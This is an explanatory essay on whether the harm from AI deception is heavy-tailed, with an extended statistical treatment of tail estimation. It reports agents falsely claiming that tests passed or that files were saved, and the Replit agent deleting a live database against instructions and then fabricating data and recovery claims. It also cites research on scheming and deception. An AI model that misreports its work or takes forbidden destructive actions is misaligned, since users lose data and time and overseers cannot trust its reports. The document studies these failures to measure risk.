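# How harm is distributed across AI deceptions, and whether the worst few make up most of the total

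## The question and the argument to be tested

An AI system deceives when its behaviour leaves people with a false belief and serves some end other than telling them the truth. Researchers have documented deception in game-playing programs, in chatbots and, increasingly, in agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out tasks by editing files, running commands and operating other software. In most of the recorded cases somebody lost a little time and patience, but in a few a company lost data. The question is how harm is distributed between these extremes, and whether the total harm from deception in a deployment depends mainly on how often the system deceives or on the few worst cases.

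### Deceptive acts, small and large

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of early examples, gives a common definition of deception, "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without literal beliefs or wishes if its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and something other than accuracy, often something that training rewarded, explains the pattern.

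The unit for adding up harm is the *deceptive act*. This is a single occasion on which an AI system causes or maintains a false belief in the people it works for, in a way that serves some aim of its behaviour. As above, "aim" means only an outcome that the behaviour tends to bring about, such as getting a task accepted as finished. An honest mistake is not a deceptive act, however much harm it causes.

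Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent edits the code, skips the tests and reports that they all passed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found cases where agents claimed that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In the ordinary case, the developer runs the tests, sees the failure, asks again and loses perhaps ten minutes.

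A second example is an agent that hides a destructive change to a company's live data. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a software platform, and had told it to make no changes for the time being. The agent deleted his live production database. Then, by Lemkin's account in SFist (2025), it fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. He later recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Both agents gave a false account of their own work, but far more depended on the second account.

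Even the Replit case is ambiguous. Fortune reported that Lemkin left open whether the agent had made up its answer about recovery or simply lacked the information. If it lacked the information, that answer was an honest mistake, though the fabricated data is harder to excuse. In a laboratory, researchers can settle such doubts by controlling what the agent has seen. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,532 test cases, gives the agent the relevant facts, such as a tool message stating that a file does not exist, and then checks whether it claims to have downloaded the file anyway. Researchers don't have that control in the field. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of 547 safety failures reported by users of coding tools, applies the label "deception" to any claim of having done something without evidence of doing it, and expressly makes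 no claim about intent. Field counts of deception therefore probably include some honest mistakes.

### Rate, severity and total harm

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The *rate* is the share of interactions that contain a deceptive act. The *severity* of an act is the harm it does, measured in money unless stated otherwise. *Total harm* is the sum of the severities of all deceptive acts in a deployment over a stated period.

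Most research so far measures how often agents deceive. The deception rate in DecepEval, for example, is the share of test cases in which a language-model judge marks the agent's behaviour as deceptive. A false claim about a download counts the same as a false statement in a clinical trial. The rate is a sensible way to compare models, but it leaves out how much harm each act would have done, which varies enormously. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected an agent. About 90 percent led only to wasted effort and lost trust, while eleven did damage that was hard to reverse. Those episodes cover every sort of misbehaviour, including false reports, so they illustrate how widely harm varies but don't measure that variation for deception alone.

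The link between the three quantities is a sum. Write K for the number of deceptive acts in the period and X₁, X₂ and so on for their severities. Total harm is then

H = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_K

K is itself random. It depends on the rate and on the *deployment scale*, the number of interactions the system handles in the period. With n interactions and a rate of p, the expected number of acts is n × p. Insurance mathematicians have long used sums of this kind, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses one for catastrophic losses from AI, with severities drawn independently from one distribution. The simplest version in the paper uses an exponential distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. The formula can therefore hold whether or not a few acts make up most of the harm, which depends on the severity distribution chosen.

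Some severities in the sum will be zero because a reviewer or an automatic check catches the false report before anyone relies on it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, separates the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the size of that harm. For simplicity, the sum above includes the harmless acts, which lowers the average severity.

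The figures in this running example are invented and are not estimates. A system handles a billion interactions in a year, and one in 100,000 contains a deceptive act, so the expected number of deceptive acts is 10,000. If their mean severity is $300, the expected total harm is $3 million. The example's rate of deception is far below the 1.5 to 58 percent that Xu and colleagues measured on the neutral versions of their tasks, but they designed those tasks to test for deception.

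The count in this example varies little. If the acts occur independently, K has a standard deviation of about 100, so it would fall between 9,800 and 10,200 in roughly 19 years out of 20. Multiplying the expected count by the mean severity gives the correct expected total for a severity distribution of any shape, provided that its mean is finite and the number of acts is independent of their severity. The expected total is therefore $3 million, but we can't tell from these figures whether the worst act of the year cost $3,000 or $1 million.

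Suppose a company's AI committed 10,000 deceptive acts in a year, at a total cost of $3 million. If the worst act cost $3,000, it made up 0.1% of the total, and the company would not notice its absence from the accounts. If it cost $1 million, it caused a third of the year's harm, and the other 9,999 acts averaged about $200 each. An auditor who drew 100 acts at random would then have a 1% chance of including the worst one, and would otherwise estimate the average at around $200 and the total at around $2 million. The rate of deception, the mean cost and the total cost are the same in both cases.

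### The argument

The argument to be tested holds that AI deception resembles the second case. It runs:

1. The severities of deceptive acts are heavy-tailed: very large losses are rare, but their frequency falls off only slowly with size.
2. If severities are heavy-tailed, the worst few acts set the total.
3. A larger deployment draws more acts from the same distribution of severities, each independently of the others.

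Therefore deployment scale matters mainly through the tail, because more interactions mean more chances of an extremely costly act.

The first premise is an empirical claim, and no one has yet fitted a severity distribution to AI deceptions, whether measured in money or in lives. The second is mathematical, and whether it is true depends on how heavy the tail is. The third is an assumption about how AI systems fail, and it is doubtful when every copy runs on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats the shared model as a common shock whose effect does not shrink as more agents are added.

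The conclusion is also easy to overstate, because at a fixed rate of deception and a fixed mean severity, doubling the number of interactions doubles the expected total harm, regardless of the shape of the tail. The defensible claim is that most of the added harm comes from a few rare acts, and that the ordinary ones add little, however many there are.

Insurers, who would have to pay for the losses, take the first two premises seriously. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, warns that without an effort to control extreme risks, losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed", with rare, severe events making up most of the expected loss. It estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025 while the largest losses grew. The standard example in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that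 invented a refund policy, but by 2025 it was a lawsuit by a Minnesota solar company that had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars after Google's AI search feature fabricated claims about it.

This is thin support for premise 1. The examples are fabrications that show no sign of an aim, so they may all be honest mistakes in the sense used here, and Trout and colleagues concede that their incident data are noisy. By the same estimate, the number of incidents was also doubling every year. More incidents tend to produce a larger maximum even when the distribution stays the same, so growing use alone would tend to make the worst case worse.

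If the argument is false because severities are thin-tailed, harm is easier to predict and reduce. A company could estimate the average harm from a few hundred acts, multiply it by the expected number of acts, and forecast next year's total fairly accurately. Halving the rate of deception would visibly halve the harm within a year. If the argument is true, several years of low harm in a row prove little, and a low average rate of deception is poor reassurance. Spending money to limit the damage the worst act can do might then do more good than spending it to make deception rarer.

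### Counting acts and attributing losses

Two choices about how to count can change the answer before anyone collects data. The first is what counts as a single act. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them. Of those, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. That makes 162 events if each report counts as one, or at least 319 if each claim does, with any resulting harm divided among more events.

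The same problem arises over time and across users. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts showing AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users had not set, or doing something close to it, and merged 895 credible reports into 698 distinct incidents. Merging posts about the same event is uncontroversial, though error-prone. But in one incident, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist, which could count as one long deception or as a separate one each time the user asked.

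Insurers have fought for decades over what counts as one event, because policies cap the payment per event. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify whether similar fabrications caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

The choice between counting occasions and counting events can greatly change the result. Suppose that, in the running example, one faulty update produced the same false assurance in 3,000 of the 10,000 acts, and that each cost exactly $300. None stands out when they are counted separately, but as a single event they cost $900,000, nearly a third of the total, although no user lost a dollar more. The definition above counts occasions, so these are 3,000 acts with a common cause. The faulty update is therefore evidence against the independence in premise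 3 and has no bearing on premise 1. Counting by event will give heavier tails from the same records.

The other choice is how much of a loss to attribute to the deception and how much to the underlying error. The natural test is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had told the truth at that moment. Sometimes this is easy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a coding agent that said it had saved a user's files to disk when it had only kept them in its working memory. It confirmed this both times the user asked, and the files were lost when the system compressed that memory. A truthful answer would presumably have saved them, so practically the whole loss is due to the deception.

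In the Replit case the order was reversed. The agent had already deleted the database when it began making false statements, so honesty would not have prevented the deletion. On the strict test, the deception's harm was only the delay and extra work it caused, a small part of what made the case famous. Even the full loss is uncertain. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss, which is hard to reconcile with Lemkin's recovery of the data.

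Concealment can also cause more damage than the original fault. Al Hasan and Biswas report that an agent set up a cloud database at $375 a month for a job that should have cost about $30 in all, and that the developer noticed only after six months, when the bill had reached $2,400. They class this as waste and do not call it deception. But if the agent had assured the developer in the first month that the costs were trivial, the error would account for the first $375 and the lie for about $2,000. The strict test could therefore thin the tail, by removing disasters that were already complete when the deception began, or fatten it, by adding the damage from faults that a lie kept hidden.

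Existing records rarely allow the strict test. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false report took a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time and a mean of 12.7, which suggests that a minority of cases took much longer. But part of that time went into finishing work the agent had left undone, and they state that their data cannot isolate the false report's effect on the outcome of the task. Trout and colleagues expect a related problem with insurance claims, because without proper technical logs an insurer often cannot establish whether a loss came from the underlying model or from the way a customer had set it up. Published figures for AI incidents therefore mostly cover the whole loss, including the part due to error, and will tend to overstate the severity of the deception.

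## Thin tails, heavy tails and how to tell them apart

Premise 1, that severities are heavy-tailed, is about how fast large losses become rare. Let X be the severity of one deceptive act, in dollars of harm, and P(X > x) the chance that it exceeds x. X is *thin-tailed* if this chance falls at least exponentially fast, meaning that for some positive number t it stays below a constant times e^(−tx) at every x. Otherwise X is *heavy-tailed*. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) draws the same boundary using the mean of e^(tX), which is finite for some positive t if the tail is thin and infinite for every positive t if it is heavy.

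### Three distributions

The *exponential distribution* lies right at the boundary and counts as thin-tailed:

P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)

Here m is the mean. The wait for the next call at a helpline is roughly exponential if calls arrive independently at a steady average rate. If the mean wait is five minutes, 14 percent of waits exceed ten minutes, but only about one in 160,000 exceeds an hour.

The *lognormal distribution* describes a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve:

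P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, e^μ is the median, and σ measures the spread of the logarithms. The product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, and household incomes below the very top roughly follow one. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 7.4 times the median when σ = 2. The lognormal is heavy-tailed for every value of σ.

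The *Pareto distribution*, or power law, has a minimum value x₀ and an exponent α, the *tail index*:

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α, for x at or above x₀

City sizes are a standard example of a heavy tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that the average US city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census, an unhelpful figure because so many people live in cities hundreds of times larger. They found that a Pareto tail with an index of about 1.4 fitted well for cities above about 52,000 inhabitants. The formula fails below that size, as most real power laws do below some minimum.

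### The tail index

The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. In an invented example from Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 has more than $4 million and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Doubling the threshold divides the number of people above it by four, and since 2² = 4, the tail index α is 2.

The same doubling argument shows when the mean is finite. Sort losses into bands, each twice as high as the one below it: $100 to $200, $200 to $400 and so on. From one band to the next, the number of losses falls by a factor of 2^α and their size doubles, so the contribution to the mean is multiplied by 2^(1−α). At α = 1.5, each band adds about 71 percent as much as the one below it, so the mean is finite. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount and the bands never end, so the mean is infinite. Variance depends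 on squared losses, which quadruple from band to band, so it is infinite when α is 2 or less.

A sample average still settles on the true mean when the variance is infinite, but more slowly. With a finite variance, halving the typical error takes four times as much data. With an infinite variance, it takes eight times as much at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at α = 1.1. Taleb calculates, for a family of distributions with power-law tails, how many observations are needed to match the precision of 30 observations from a normal distribution. The answer is 737 at α = 1.5 and nearly 1.9 million at α = 1.25.

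When α is 1 or less, the average of a growing sample never settles, because ever larger losses keep pushing it up. The expected total harm is then infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of such cases, points out that expected shortfall, which regulators use to measure the average loss in the worst cases, can also become infinite and so can't guide how much capital to hold.

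Clauset and colleagues report the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index used here, so their 2.5 corresponds to a tail index of 1.5.

### Heavy, fat, long and subexponential

Writers use the terms for tails inconsistently. "Fat-tailed" often means the same as "heavy-tailed", but many writers reserve it for power laws, which excludes the lognormal. Taleb uses "thick" for any distribution with heavier tails than the normal and "fat" for the extreme cases, and avoids "heavy" and "long".

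In the technical sense, a distribution of losses is "long-tailed" if a loss that has passed some very high level will almost certainly exceed it by a further $1,000, or by any other fixed amount. The exponential distribution is not long-tailed, because the chance of a further $1,000 is the same at every level. In business writing, the "long tail" instead means the many products that each sell very little.

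The most confusing term is "subexponential", which has two nearly opposite meanings. In the study of heavy tails, it describes distributions in which a very large sum of two independent values is almost always due to one of them. Their tails fall more slowly than an exponential. In the branch of probability concerned with upper limits on how far averages can stray, it describes tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential. Readers of a theorem about "subexponential losses" have to check which definition applies.

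The classes of heavy-tailed distributions are nested. Every power law is subexponential, every subexponential distribution is long-tailed, and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. None of these statements holds in reverse. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) maps the classes and gives a simple example of a heavy-tailed distribution that is not long-tailed. It notes that long-tailed distributions that are not subexponential are harder to construct. The lognormal is subexponential but not a power law, a difference that matters in practice.

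### How much of the harm the worst 1% hold

The share of all harm caused by the worst 1% of acts directly measures how much of the total lies in the tail. Knowing only that the tail is heavy is not enough to determine this share. Economists calculate such shares for wealth with the Lorenz curve, which gives the share of total wealth held by the poorest fraction of a population. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* (2023) derives the curve for the exponential and Pareto distributions, and *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives it for the lognormal. For harm, subtracting the curve's value at 1 − q from one gives the share caused by the worst fraction q of acts.

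A Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum severity of x₀ = $100 has a mean of αx₀/(α − 1) = 1.5 × 100/0.5 = $300, as in the running example.

1. Find the severity that only 1% of acts exceed. Setting (100/x)^1.5 = 0.01 gives x = $2,154.
2. Find the average severity of those acts. The part of a Pareto above any level is again a Pareto with the same α, so their average is three times the new minimum, or $6,463.
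3. Multiply by their frequency and divide by the overall mean: 0.01 × 6,463/300 = 0.215.

The worst 1% of acts therefore cause about 22% of the harm. In a year with 10,000 acts and $3 million of expected harm, that is about $646,000 from 100 acts. By the same steps, the worst fraction q of acts causes a share q^(1−1/α) of the harm.

The table compares four distributions, all with a mean of $300. In the lognormal formula, z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. For the worst 1%, z is 2.326.

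| Severity distribution | Share of the worst fraction q | Worst 1% | Median act | Chance of exceeding $30,000 | Chance of exceeding $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | q(1 − ln q) | 6% | $208 | practically nil | practically nil |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | Φ(σ − z) | 37% | $41 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 96 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | q^(1−1/α) | 22% | $159 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 5.2 million |
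| Pareto, α = 1.1 | q^(1−1/α) | 66% | $51 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 350,000 |

An index of 1.1 is plausible. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates about that value for wealth in the United States, so the richest fifth would hold about 86 percent of it. The 80/20 rule corresponds to an index of about 1.16, as *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) shows.

In the two middle rows, the lognormal has a lighter far tail than the Pareto with α = 1.5, and makes a loss of $3 million about 18 times less likely. Yet the worst 1% of acts hold much more of the total under the lognormal, because it makes any loss between a few hundred dollars and about $190,000 more likely. The Pareto is heavier above $190,000, but only about one act in 80,000 causes a loss that large. At 10,000 acts a year, that would happen about once in eight years.

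This is because the lognormal has no fixed tail index. The probability of exceeding a given level of harm falls slowly at first, then faster as the level rises. With σ = 2, it falls like a power law with an index of 0.4 at the median, 1.3 at the threshold for the worst 1%, and 2 at the threshold for the worst 0.01%. Most of the harm comes from the range where the probability is still falling slowly.

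A lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its worst cases can also make up little of the total. With σ = 0.5, the worst 1% hold only 3.4%, less than under the exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. With σ = 3, they hold 75%. Taleb calls the lognormal one of the strangest things in statistics because it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very thick-tailed one when its variance is high. Premise 1 is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, because even if harm is heavy-tailed, we need the value of σ or α to tell whether a few acts cause most of it.

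### Estimating a tail from data

The oldest method is to plot the chance of exceeding x against x on logarithmic axes. A power law (Pareto) distribution gives a straight line, while a lognormal curves downwards. But when Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all three plots looked roughly straight, so a straight line is only weak evidence of a power law.

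The *mean excess plot* is a better picture. It shows, for each threshold v, the average amount by which losses above v exceed it. For an exponential with a mean of $300, that average is $300 at every threshold. For the Pareto with α = 1.5, it is v/(α − 1), or twice the threshold, which gives $2,000 at a threshold of $1,000 and $20,000 at $10,000. The lognormal with σ = 2 gives about $2,600 and $13,000 at the same two thresholds, so its curve rises but flattens. A flat plot suggests an exponential tail, and a rising straight line suggests a power law.

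The mean excess plot works worst for the heaviest tails, where it would be most useful. The mean excess does not exist if α is 1 or less, and if α is slightly higher, a few huge losses make the right-hand end of the plot unstable. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes the plot as being of limited value for heavy tails and proposes a substitute that does not need a finite mean.

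Behind these methods stands a theorem about what lies above a high threshold, which Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved in the 1970s. For a very wide class of distributions, the excess Y over a high enough threshold approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(Y > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/b)^(−1/ξ)

The scale b depends on the threshold, and the shape ξ governs the tail. A positive ξ means a power law with α = 1/ξ, a ξ of zero means an exponential, and a negative ξ means that losses have an upper limit. An analyst can therefore ignore thousands of small losses, whatever their distribution, and fit only b and ξ to the large ones. But the threshold may have to be very high for this to work. A lognormal has a ξ of zero in the limit, but at any threshold that real data reach, it will look like a power law.

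The *Hill estimator* is the standard quick way to estimate α when the tail is a power law. It divides each of the largest losses by the same threshold, which is the next-largest loss after them, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. This average estimates 1/α. If the five largest losses are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 times the sixth, the logarithms average 0.83 and the estimate of α is 1.2.

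Five losses are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 100 losses and an estimate of 1.5, it is 0.15, so the data fit any index from about 1.2 to 1.8. If the whole distribution is Pareto, the worst 1% of losses make up 46% of the harm at an index of 1.2 and 13% at 1.8. The estimator also gives a tail index for data without a power-law tail, such as exponential data, because its estimate of 1/α is always positive.

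Estimates of how heavy a tail is depend on where the tail is taken to begin. If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the estimate, and if it is too high, too few losses remain for a reliable one. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold, which suggests that none is fully satisfactory. In its example of 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, lowering the threshold kept raising the once-in-a-century rainfall calculated with the Hill estimator, but barely changed the result from a generalized Pareto distribution fitted by maximum likelihood.

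They also suggest a minimum of about 20 losses above the threshold, and Clauset and colleagues prefer 50. Tang and colleagues found eleven hard-to-reverse episodes among 16,118, which would be too few by either standard even if each had a dollar figure.

### Power law or lognormal?

Clauset and colleagues also devised a formal test. They fit a power law and measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. Then they generate thousands of artificial datasets from the fitted law and measure the same gap in each. If fewer than one in ten of the artificial datasets have a larger gap than the real data, they reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare it with alternatives such as the lognormal by calculating which one makes the observed data more probable.

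They applied this to 24 datasets that other researchers had conjectured to be power laws, including wars, blackouts, book sales and web traffic. Seventeen passed the first test, but they could rule out a lognormal for only one of the 24. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* were a truly convincing power law. In trials on artificial data, samples of 100 or fewer were usually too small to reject a power law even when the data came from an exponential.

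If two curves agree over the range of the data, the choice between them hardly matters for questions about ordinary years. But Clauset and colleagues warn that such curves can differ enormously when extended to events larger than any on record. In the table above, the chance of a $30,000 loss differs by a factor of about 2.5 between the lognormal and the Pareto with α = 1.5, and the chance of a $3 million loss differs by a factor of 18. A forecast of the worst possible deception would depend largely on the choice of formula, and more on reasoning about how such losses arise than on the data.

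### Why the average loss usually looks too small

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, large losses account for much of the mean, and most samples don't contain them. Taleb estimates that 92 percent of observations fall below the true mean in a power law close to the 80/20 rule.

In a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a mean of $300, only one act in 10,000 costs more than $118,000, but such acts contribute 43 percent of the mean. A year with 10,000 acts has a 37 percent chance of including none that costly, and the average severity in such years is about $170. Even when one or two such acts occur, they are seldom large enough to make up the difference. The yearly average falls below $300 in about nine years out of ten, and in the tenth it can be far higher. The sample mean is exactly right when averaged over all possible years, but a company with records for only one or two years can't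 rely on that.

Taleb recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it, since α depends on the general pattern of large losses and less on whether one enormous loss happened to occur. This is an improvement, but when α is close to 1, small errors in it change the calculated mean a lot. With the minimum severity held at the same $27, an estimate of 1.2 instead of 1.1 lowers the mean from $300 to $164. Errors of that size are routine even when α is estimated from 100 large losses.

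### A ceiling on every loss

Losses from deception have an upper limit, because a company can lose at most what it is worth and the world's wealth is finite. Any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean and variance and is thin-tailed by the strict definition, so premise 1 is literally false of every real loss. The premise is useful when read as a claim that severities behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters, up to some very high limit.

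Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, study losses with a ceiling so high that nobody has seen a loss near it. The data then look exactly like data from a distribution without a ceiling, and the estimated α may well be below 1, which would imply an infinite mean. The ceiling makes the true mean finite, but they consider the sample average "essentially useless" for estimating it.

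Suppose that severities follow a Pareto with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $10, except that any loss above a ceiling C counts as C. The mean is then

(x₀^α C^(1−α) − αx₀)/(1 − α)

The mean loss is about $460 with a ceiling of $1 million, about $1,950 with a ceiling of $1 billion, and about $7,900 with a ceiling of $1 trillion. In a year with 10,000 acts, the chance that at least one loss reaches $1 billion is 0.4 percent. The company's records would therefore almost certainly be the same under the two higher ceilings, although one mean is four times the other.

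Taleb and Cirillo address this by taking the ceiling from outside knowledge. They stretch the scale of losses so that the ceiling moves to infinity while values far below it hardly change, fit a generalized Pareto tail to the stretched data, and convert the result back into what they call the *shadow mean*. For war deaths, Taleb reports shadow means 3.3 to 3.8 times the sample means, depending on the minimum death toll for including a conflict. For epidemics, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population as the ceiling.

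The method gives a finite answer instead of an infinite one, but it needs two assumptions that we can't test with the data. The ceiling must be right, and the same tail index must hold until close to that ceiling. For deaths, the world's population is an uncontroversial ceiling, but for the harm from an AI system's deception, the ceiling could be one customer's savings or the value of a large company, depending on what the system can reach.

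A low ceiling is different because ordinary records include losses that reach it. If the system in the last example could never cause a loss above $10,000, the mean loss would be about $159. About 40 of the year's 10,000 acts would reach the limit, so the company could estimate its average loss from its own accounts.

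## When the worst few acts set the total

According to Premise 2, the worst few acts set the total if severities are heavy-tailed. "Set the total" can mean that (1) the single worst act makes up a large share of the total in a typical year, (2) one act is probably the reason when a year turns out unusually bad, or (3) much of the harm, averaged over many years, comes from acts above some high threshold. The same distribution can satisfy one of these and fail another, so each needs its own test on the running example of 10,000 acts with a mean severity of $300.

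### The largest act's share of a typical total

With exponential severities, the worst of the 10,000 acts costs more than about $2,900 in half of all years. That amount is 0.1% of a $3 million total. Ten times as many acts would multiply the total by ten but add only about $690 to the cost of the worst act.

With a Pareto distribution, the typical worst of n acts costs

x₀ × (n/ln 2)^(1/α)

For a minimum of $100 and α = 1.5, this gives about $59,000, or 2% of the total. That is twenty times the exponential figure, but leaving the worst act out of a company's accounts would still barely change the total. Under this distribution, an act costing $1 million or more, like the one in the opening example, occurs in only about one year in a hundred.

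The worst act's share also shrinks as the number of acts, n, increases. The total grows in proportion to n, while the worst act grows as n^(1/α), so its share falls roughly as n^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5, ten times as many acts cut the share by about half. At α = 1.1, they cut it by only about a fifth, so the worst act can still be a noticeable part of the total in very large samples, though its share eventually fades. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, cites a proof by O'Brien that the largest value's share of the sum tends to zero if and only if the mean is finite.

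When α is below 1, the worst acts' share of the total does not fall toward zero as more acts are added. At α = 0.7, each of the bands used earlier to test for a finite mean contributes about 81% as much as the band twice as high, so the contributions shrink on the way down from the largest loss and add up to a fixed multiple of it. Bingham and Teugels proved that, as the number of acts grows, the expected ratio of the total to the largest loss tends to 1/(1 − α), which is 2 at α = 0.5, 3.3 at α = 0.7 and 10 at α = 0.9.

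Integrating Nguyen's formula for the distribution of the ratio at α = 0.7 gives the worst act an average share of about 45% of the total. This is higher than the 30% found by inverting the average ratio of 3.3, because the average of a reciprocal is greater than the reciprocal of the average.

Theft of personal data may be a real example. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, cite an earlier estimate of α ≈ 0.7 for the number of records stolen in large breaches. They infer that the largest breach should be about 0.43 times as large as all the others combined, which is equivalent to the earlier figure of 30% of the total. Their own estimates of α are even lower, but they also find an upper limit of about 200 million records per breach, which makes the mean finite.

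The table shows typical years for six distributions. The first five have a mean of $300. The last has no mean, so its minimum of $10 is arbitrary, but the choice of minimum hardly affects the shares.

| Severity distribution | Typical worst act | Its share of the total | Share of the ten worst acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $2,900 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | $8,200 | 0.3% | 2% |
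| Lognormal, σ = 2 | $83,000 | 3% | 12% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $59,000 | 2% | 8% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $165,000 | 9% | 25% |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | $9 million | 40% | 80% |

The 9% for α = 1.1 is a share of a typical total of about $1.9 million. The expected total is still $3 million, but the total is well below that in most years.

If "the worst few" means ten acts out of 10,000, they make up most of the total harm only in the last row. They account for a substantial minority at α = 1.1 and a small minority at α = 1.5.

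The worst act affects the total's year-to-year variation more than the total itself. Bingham and Teugels also proved that, for α between 1 and 2, the largest value and the gap between the total and its expected value stay of the same order of magnitude however many values there are. At α = 1.5, the worst act is therefore a small part of what the company loses, but it can be a large part of the error in the company's forecast.

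### One act behind an unusually bad year

Suppose a year's total comes out far above $3 million. Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes*, describe two ways this can happen. When the tails are thin, all the inputs shift a little in the same direction, which is called the "conspiracy principle". The "catastrophe principle" applies to subexponential tails, where a few inputs, often just one, are enormous and the rest are of ordinary size.

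If the costs of acts follow an exponential distribution and the number of acts varies at random, a year with a total of $3.3 million would most likely have about 10,500 acts averaging $315. That is about 5% more acts than usual, with an average cost about 5% higher. The worst act would still cost only around $3,000. The chance of such a year is less than one in a billion.

Under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the year's total has about a 1% chance of exceeding $4 million. When it does, the cause is usually a single act costing around $1 million or more, and the harm from the year's other acts is ordinary.

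The mathematical result behind this is the *single big jump*. If severities are subexponential, in the sense that large sums come from one value, then for very large x

P(H > x) ≈ E[K] × P(X > x)

where H is the total harm, K the number of acts and X the severity of one act. The factor E[K] is there because any of the acts could be the enormous one. Combinations of several large acts drop out of the formula because they are so much less likely. Take two acts from the Pareto with α = 1.5. The chance that at least one of them exceeds $100,000 is about one in 16,000, while the chance that both exceed $50,000 is one in 125 million.

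*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* uses two draws from a Weibull distribution, in which P(X > x) falls as e^(−x^k), to show when a single draw makes up most of a large total. When the sum of the two is very large, nearly all of it comes from one of them if k is below 1, which makes the tail heavy, while they contribute about equally if k is above 1. In the borderline case of k = 1, the exponential distribution, every way of dividing a given sum between the two is equally likely.

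*Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (Peters, Targino and Shevchenko, 2013) gives a general version of the formula, which also requires the number of losses to be independent of their sizes and to have a thin tail. If the number of losses has a heavier tail than their sizes, a different formula applies, and a terrible year comes from an extraordinary number of ordinary losses. For example, one faulty update could set off thousands of false reports. Premise 1 doesn't rule this out, because it is only about the sizes of losses.

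### How bad the year has to be

"Very large x" conceals a difficulty. In the running example with α = 1.5, the formula puts the chance of a total above $4 million at 0.125%, when the true figure is about 1%. It ignores the roughly $3 million that the other acts contribute in any year. A better version measures the excess over the expected total:

P(H > E[H] + y) ≈ E[K] × P(X > y)

An excess of $1 million then has a chance of 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%.

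Even this version fails when y is small, because ordinary variation among thousands of acts can also produce a modest excess. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) works out how large y must be for a single big jump to be the likely explanation. Many small deviations must be less likely than one huge act to produce the excess, and the ordinary fluctuation of the other acts must be too small to affect the chance that one act makes up the excess.

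For a power law with α above 2, so that the variance is finite, the takeover comes at an excess of roughly

s × √((α − 2) × n × ln n)

where s is the standard deviation of one severity. With α = 3, a mean of $300 and exactly 10,000 acts, s is $173 and the boundary is about $53,000, or three standard deviations of the total. A year that is 1% over budget would come from many slightly worse acts. A single act becomes the better explanation only above about 2%, and years that bad are already rare.

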